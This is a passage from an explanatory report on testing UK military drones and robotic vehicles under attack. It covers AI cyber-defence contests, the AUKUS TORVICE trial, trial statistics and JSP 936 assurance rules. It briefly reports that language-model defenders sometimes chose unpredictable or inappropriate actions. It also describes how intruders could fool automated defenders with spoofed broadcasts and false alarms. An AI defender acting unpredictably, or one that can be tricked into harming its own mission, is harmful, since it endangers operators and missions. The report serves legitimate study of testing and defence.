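| Try to recover drones at random | −8,310 | 0 |
| Always remove intruders from one's own drone | −7,397 | 11 |
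| Learned defenders without messages | −7,618 | 8 |
| Learned defenders with messages | −6,745 | 19 |
| Rules written by experts | −1,578 | 85 |
| Seven rule-based and eleven learned defenders | −1,488 | 86 |
| No malware | −355 | 100 |

Under the expert rules, every healthy drone repeatedly broadcasts its identity number. When malware takes over a drone, the broadcasts stop, and its neighbours notice. They try to recover the drone or block its traffic, and pass on a warning with its number. Five bits are enough to identify any of 18 drones, so two identity numbers and a marker for relayed warnings need only 11 of the 16 available bits.

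The learned defenders did badly partly because they had no memory of which neighbours had recently gone silent. They also lost points when drones were simply out of range, making it harder to learn which actions helped. Giving them better information improved their score from −7,618 to −6,884. The researchers then gradually introduced learned defenders into a team that followed the expert rules. Performance improved at first, but fell once the team included more than 14 learned defenders.

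The mixed team's advantage over the expert rules was small, at 90 points, but it is probably real, since it is nearly three times the standard error with 1,000 games each. The learned defenders also relied on the warning system that the experts had designed, so the result is better evidence for good communication between drones than for learning without expert help.

Hicks and colleagues' rules ranked first in the preliminary ranking of July 2023, which listed 12 approaches from eight teams. Expert rules from several teams scored well above every purely learned entry. Dstl funded the Turing team's work and helped build the contest, but the simulator is public, so other researchers can check the scores. The TTCP CAGE Working Group's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes the next challenge, in which the defenders had to protect the base station that coordinates drone patrols.

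### Deceiving an automated defender

The malware in the third challenge follows fixed strategies and never imitates the defenders. A real intruder could keep broadcasting a captured drone's identity number so that neighbouring drones treat it as healthy. It could also send false warnings about healthy drones, making the defenders waste capacity or block useful traffic. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to turn the system against its users in this way, and suggest training future defenders against opponents that use such tactics.

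BAE Systems found a similar weakness in the winner of the second CAGE challenge, which concerned an office network. The winner did well against the contest's own attackers but was highly exploitable by attackers that changed their strategy. BAE measured this as

exploitability = score of the best attack found − score of the usual attack

To reduce exploitability, BAE repeatedly trained new attackers to find weaknesses and new defenders to resist those attackers. Frazer-Nash (2024) reports that exploitability in this challenge fell from 39.52 to −12.50.

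The negative result of −12.50 means that the search did not find the best attack. An attacker can always keep using its usual strategy, so the best attack can never score lower than the usual one. The defender had become harder to exploit, but a more capable attacker might still succeed.

Language models can also act as defenders. The company Tulpa gave several of them different roles, such as detecting attacks and criticising proposed actions. Their average score in a simulation was −125, compared with −273 for a leading reinforcement-learning method. But they sometimes chose unpredictable or inappropriate actions, which Tulpa thought limited their use in high-risk settings. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more reliable.

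### When the defence harms the mission

A defender that correctly detects an intruder can still do damage by responding at the wrong moment. Cambridge Consultants' *Pioneering AI cyberattack response for the UK military* gives the example of a vehicle under attack in the middle of a busy junction, where stopping may be more dangerous than carrying on.

A simple model shows how the right response depends on the situation. The defender should isolate a computer if

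p × L > c

where p is the probability of a real intrusion, L is the harm that the intruder would do and c is the harm from isolating the computer. Suppose that the computer processes a drone's camera images, and that L is 10. While the drone hovers over an empty field, c might be 1, so isolation makes sense if p is above 10%. If the drone is flying between the cables beside a railway bridge, c might be 6, and the threshold rises to 60%. An adversary who can set off convincing false alarms raises p, and may get the defender to switch off the camera for them.

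The researchers address this problem in several ways. They reward defenders for completing the mission as well as for removing malware, as in the convoy. QinetiQ also measures whether a defender does harm when there is no attack. VIRA will have "rules of engagement" that influence which actions it chooses. Such rules could prevent it from restarting a flight controller while the drone is flying, but an intruder who learned about the restriction might hide there.

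Miles and colleagues also say that people will have to be involved in safety-critical uses before anyone trusts these systems. However, nobody can approve a drone's actions once it has lost its radio link. Human involvement also works best if people understand what the defender is doing. BMT and another company, Mind Foundry, showed cyber-security staff explanations based on Shapley values, the method City used to explain a drone's steering. The staff could use the surrounding information to work out why a defender had acted, but they found negative values hard to interpret and wanted simpler explanations.

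Dstl's next programme focuses on helping people understand an attack. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announced a two-year project called Autonomous Defensive Cyber, which will use ARCD's research to build tools for human defenders and, later, for teams of people and AI.

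## The AUKUS TORVICE trial and testing under attack

Researchers usually attack one part of a platform at a time, but a wartime opponent can jam the radio, falsify the satellite signals and dazzle the cameras at the same time. In late 2023 the partners in the AUKUS defence agreement used all three kinds of attack against robotic vehicles at Cultana, a training area in South Australia. They called the trial Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE).

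### The trial at Cultana

Britain and the United States supplied a network of ground vehicles. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024), these stood in for autonomous launchers and other uncrewed vehicles taking part in long-range strikes, though none carried weapons. They completed or attempted "a large number of missions", according to Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. These included route reconnaissance, in which a vehicle goes ahead to check a road. Dstl and the British armed forces took part, and scientists from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group played the attacker.

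The trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and keep their network connected, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). A vehicle that loses its connection may still inspect the road, but nobody can use what it has found until it comes back.

The official statement did not identify the vehicles, but a photograph in Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* shows an American Jeep leading two vehicles called Raptors. The US Army and Australian officials had worked together on TORVICE before it became an AUKUS trial.

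The partners had held their first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy in England in April 2023. It tested AI models on drones, according to InnovationAus, an Australian news site. Kimberly Sablon of the US Department of Defense said the partners had also carried out "rigorous red teaming". The wording leaves it unclear whether the red teaming took place in England or at Cultana.

None of these accounts says how many missions failed, with or without an attack, which attack did the most harm, or whether the scientists ever used two at once. The Australian Department of Defence describes the demonstration as a success in combining the three countries' technology to test resilience, which does not show that the vehicles were resilient.

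In December 2023, two months before the governments announced the trial, their defence ministers said they would bring resilient AI into national programmes during 2024. The trial may have influenced that decision, but the accounts contain no evidence either way. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command calls TORVICE part of an ongoing series.

Even full results would apply only partly to drones. A ground vehicle that loses its position can stop where it is, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, and a quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs down.

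### Combined attacks and knock-on failures

Suppose a vehicle navigates by satellite and switches to its cameras if the signals disappear. In separate tests, jamming makes it fail 10% of its missions and a laser makes it fail 5%. If the two effects were independent, both attacks together would cause failure in 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, of missions. But the vehicle relied on its cameras to survive the jamming and on satellite signals to survive the laser, so it might fail almost every time if it lost both.

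Failures can also spread from one part to another. For example, a false GPS time could make a drone reject its operator's signed commands. A test of the satellite receiver alone would show only the wrong time, and a test of the radio alone would show no fault. Only a test of the whole system would show the drone rejecting commands.

The same can happen between vehicles. If one vehicle relays messages for the others and a false position sends it behind a hill, the whole group may lose contact even though nobody has jammed its radios.

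An attack can also overload the people supervising the vehicles. An operator might supervise four vehicles that each normally need two minutes of help in every 20, or eight minutes in total. If an attack raises this to six minutes each, the operator has 24 minutes of work in every 20. A test with one vehicle would not reveal the problem, because the operator could easily manage six minutes.

Failures are harder to explain in a whole-system trial. If a vehicle under three attacks drives into a ditch, engineers may not know which attack caused the failure, so they still need component tests.

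### A trial with 20 missions

A simple trial could compare the same 20 missions with and without an attack. The testers toss a coin before each mission to decide which version comes first. Otherwise, practice on the first run or worse weather on the second could look like an effect of the attack. They also avoid telling the operators when to expect one. Here are some invented results:

| Measure | Without attack | Under attack |
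|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Completed without the operator's help | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Median time, minutes | 31 | 44 |

The second row matters because operators can hide a weakness in the software by working harder. Here they rescued two missions when there was no attack and five when there was one.

A mission that never finishes has no completion time. Leaving such missions out of the results can make an attack look harmless if the slowest missions are also the most likely to fail. Testers can avoid this by counting an unfinished mission as slower than any finished one and taking the median, which works as long as more than half of the missions finish.

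The completion rate fell from 90% to 60%, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.9 × 0.1)/20 + (0.6 × 0.4)/20] = 0.128

The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.128, or 5 to 55 points. This formula is unreliable for small samples, and a better one, Newcombe's, gives 3 to 53 points. The attack could therefore have anywhere from almost no effect to ruining about half of all missions.

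Ten of the 40 runs failed. If the attack made no difference, chance alone would split those failures 8 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time.

Because each mission ran twice, the testers can also compare the two runs directly. A mission that succeeded both times or failed both times reveals nothing about the attack. If the attack has no effect, each of the remaining missions is equally likely to have failed in either run, like a coin toss. The totals of 18 and 12 fit several patterns:

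| Failed only under attack | Failed only without attack | Chance of a split at least this uneven, % |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 11 |

Many researchers treat a result as significant if this chance is below 5%. The same totals can therefore be significant or not, and readers could not tell which if a government published only the totals.

To narrow the margin from 25 points to 10, the testers would need about 127 missions in each condition. Halving the margin takes four times as many missions. Dstl's "large number" at Cultana may have been enough for a precise answer, but the figure is not public.

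Testing several kinds of attack makes the trial bigger still. Jamming, lasers and false positions can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. With ten missions for each combination, every kind of attack is present in 40 missions and absent in 40, so all 80 help to estimate its average effect. It is harder to tell whether two attacks do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. That estimate has twice the standard error, so it needs four times as many missions to be as precise as the estimate of an average effect.

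A small trial can be useful for finding faults. If one vehicle ignores its operator because of a false clock, engineers can trace the cause and repair it without knowing how often the fault would occur. But they cannot conclude from 20 missions that the repaired vehicle is dependable.

### What JSP 936 requires

The main British rules on military AI are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually known as JSP 936. It applies to uncrewed platforms that contain AI and to the software that helps to command them. A trial under attack could supply evidence for several of its requirements:

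| What the project team must do | What a trial could contribute |
|---|---|
| Test how performance drops when a civilian robot moves to military conditions | The fall from 18 completed missions to 12 |
| Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the conditions the AI was designed for | How often vehicles stopped safely or did something dangerous |
| Consider failures that spread between systems | Effects on vehicles that nobody attacked |
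| Analyse how an adversary could mislead the AI or poison its training data | Results for misleading inputs, but little about training data |
| Tell the person who owns the risk about remaining weaknesses | A list of attacks that worked |

In JSP 936, the ministry requires a level of confidence that matches the harm a failure could do, but sets no pass mark, minimum number of missions or standard set of attacks. This is sensible for rules that cover both personnel software and armed vehicles, but it leaves each team to decide how much testing is enough. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle fails in fewer than 10% of missions, a team needs 29 missions in a row without a failure, or 299 to show that it fails in fewer than 1%.

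The team can also argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. Testing this for a self-driving lorry means sending human drivers on the same missions under the same attack. A small trial gives weak support for this argument too. If humans completed 13 of 20 missions and the software completed 12, the results might look nearly equal, but the software's true completion rate could still be up to 35 percentage points lower.

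Approval depends on a rating for ethical risk. Military organisations can handle minor and moderate risks themselves, while severe and critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior official or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Teams base the rating on the risk that remains when safeguards are "working as intended", but an attack may stop them working. If the safeguard is an operator who can order the vehicle to stop, the trial should include jamming that order.

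A team that cannot meet one of the directive's requirements can depart from it after assessing the extra risk, and the ministry describes much of the directive as an "aiming point" because many supporting tools are still in development. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who reviewed the directive in 2026, identified eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including whether evidence and argument are adequate, according to an abstract quoted in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. That year the Defence AI Centre also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence.

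### From a trial to a fielded vehicle

A good result at Cultana would not automatically apply to a vehicle in Estonia two years later. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes the general point that testers collect evidence from a particular system, under particular conditions and with particular measures. It therefore treats the argument that connects the evidence to real use as a separate part of the case for a system. Here, somebody would have to explain why snow, forest, newer software and a different opponent should not change the result.

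The opponent is the hardest to allow for. Rain does not change in response to a vehicle's defences, but an opponent who finds that jamming no longer works will try something else. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, warns that adversarial conditions can undermine a safety case built on testing alone. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* likewise warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service. (CSIS is an American think tank.)

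JSP 936 partly addresses this by requiring teams to monitor performance in use, analyse differences between the test and the real environment, and check after an update that the AI has not lost old abilities. Repeating a fixed set of missions under attack after every update would help with the last check. Testers would also need new attacks, or developers might learn to pass the test without making the vehicle much harder to attack in other ways.

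### Stopping or carrying on

Safety engineers traditionally want a machine to stop when it meets conditions it was not designed for, but a commander may need it to continue. JSP 936 requires careful thought about both options where hostile action could push an AI outside its design conditions, but prescribes neither.

The choice affects how testers should score a mission. Suppose that two vehicles produce these results under attack:

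| Vehicle | Completed | Stopped safely | Did something dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 1 | 4 |

Vehicle B is better if the testers count only completed missions, but it was dangerous in a fifth of them. Vehicle A avoided danger by abandoning missions more often, which an enemy could exploit by jamming it whenever it approached. The people who have to approve the vehicle would not see this trade-off between safety and completion from a completion rate alone.

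The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates the danger that military drones pose to people. In *Drone Regulations*, Dransfield explains that the MAA has separate rules for uncrewed aircraft, scaled to their risk, because nobody is aboard to be hurt. These aircraft range from hand-launched quadcopters to large drones that fly for long periods at high altitude.

Under this approach, hostile interference matters mainly as a possible cause of an accident. A 2-kilogram quadcopter flying at 15 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²). A 450-kilogram drone at 40 metres per second has 360,000 joules, 1,600 times as much, so there is a much stronger case for finding out how it would respond to a false position. A quadcopter that lands harmlessly whenever it is jammed may satisfy a safety regulator but be useless to the Army, because it can't complete its mission while jammed.

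### Where Britain can run such tests

In June 2026 the Defence Secretary, Dan Jarvis, opened the Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon. Its building, DroneTEX, covers 545,000 square feet (about 50,600 square metres), according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*. The centre will develop and test drones with companies and allies, but the ministry did not mention jamming, spoofing or other hostile interference in the announcement.

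Peachey (2026) reports in *MoD opens drone testing facility at Panattoni Park Swindon* that the site is indoors. This makes it easier to repeat tests in any weather. But even if the whole area were one square hall, each side would be 225 metres long, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cross it in 15 seconds. Testers could not reproduce a flight of several kilometres in which the drone gradually moves away from its operator and towards a jammer.

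Boscombe Down has a clearer role in testing under attack. In QinetiQ's *Electronic Warfare Hackathon*, five suppliers brought drones, some in use and others in development, to a temporary chamber lined to absorb radio waves. The Army and QinetiQ exposed the drones to a standard electronic warfare scenario and gave the suppliers feedback. This was meant to help companies improve their drones rather than to approve them, but a common scenario is a good basis for an approval test.

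A permanent test chamber at Boscombe Down will be large enough for a Protector drone or a Chinook helicopter. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that QinetiQ received a £20 million contract to build it, and EX2, an Australian website, gave 2026 as the opening date. The walls reduce reflections and keep radio waves from escaping, so testers can jam GPS without affecting aircraft outside and can repeat the same attack, which is difficult in the open. But a drone in a chamber cannot fly a real mission, so Britain still needs outdoor ranges like Cultana. Counter-drone exercises such as Project VANAHEIM could provide some of the outdoor evidence if testers also recorded how British drones performed.

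The Swindon centre is meant to get new technology to the armed forces "in a matter of weeks". The comparison with a 10-point margin needs 254 runs, which would take more than five working weeks at ten runs a day. If the software changes every fortnight, the trial will end with a different version from the one it started with.
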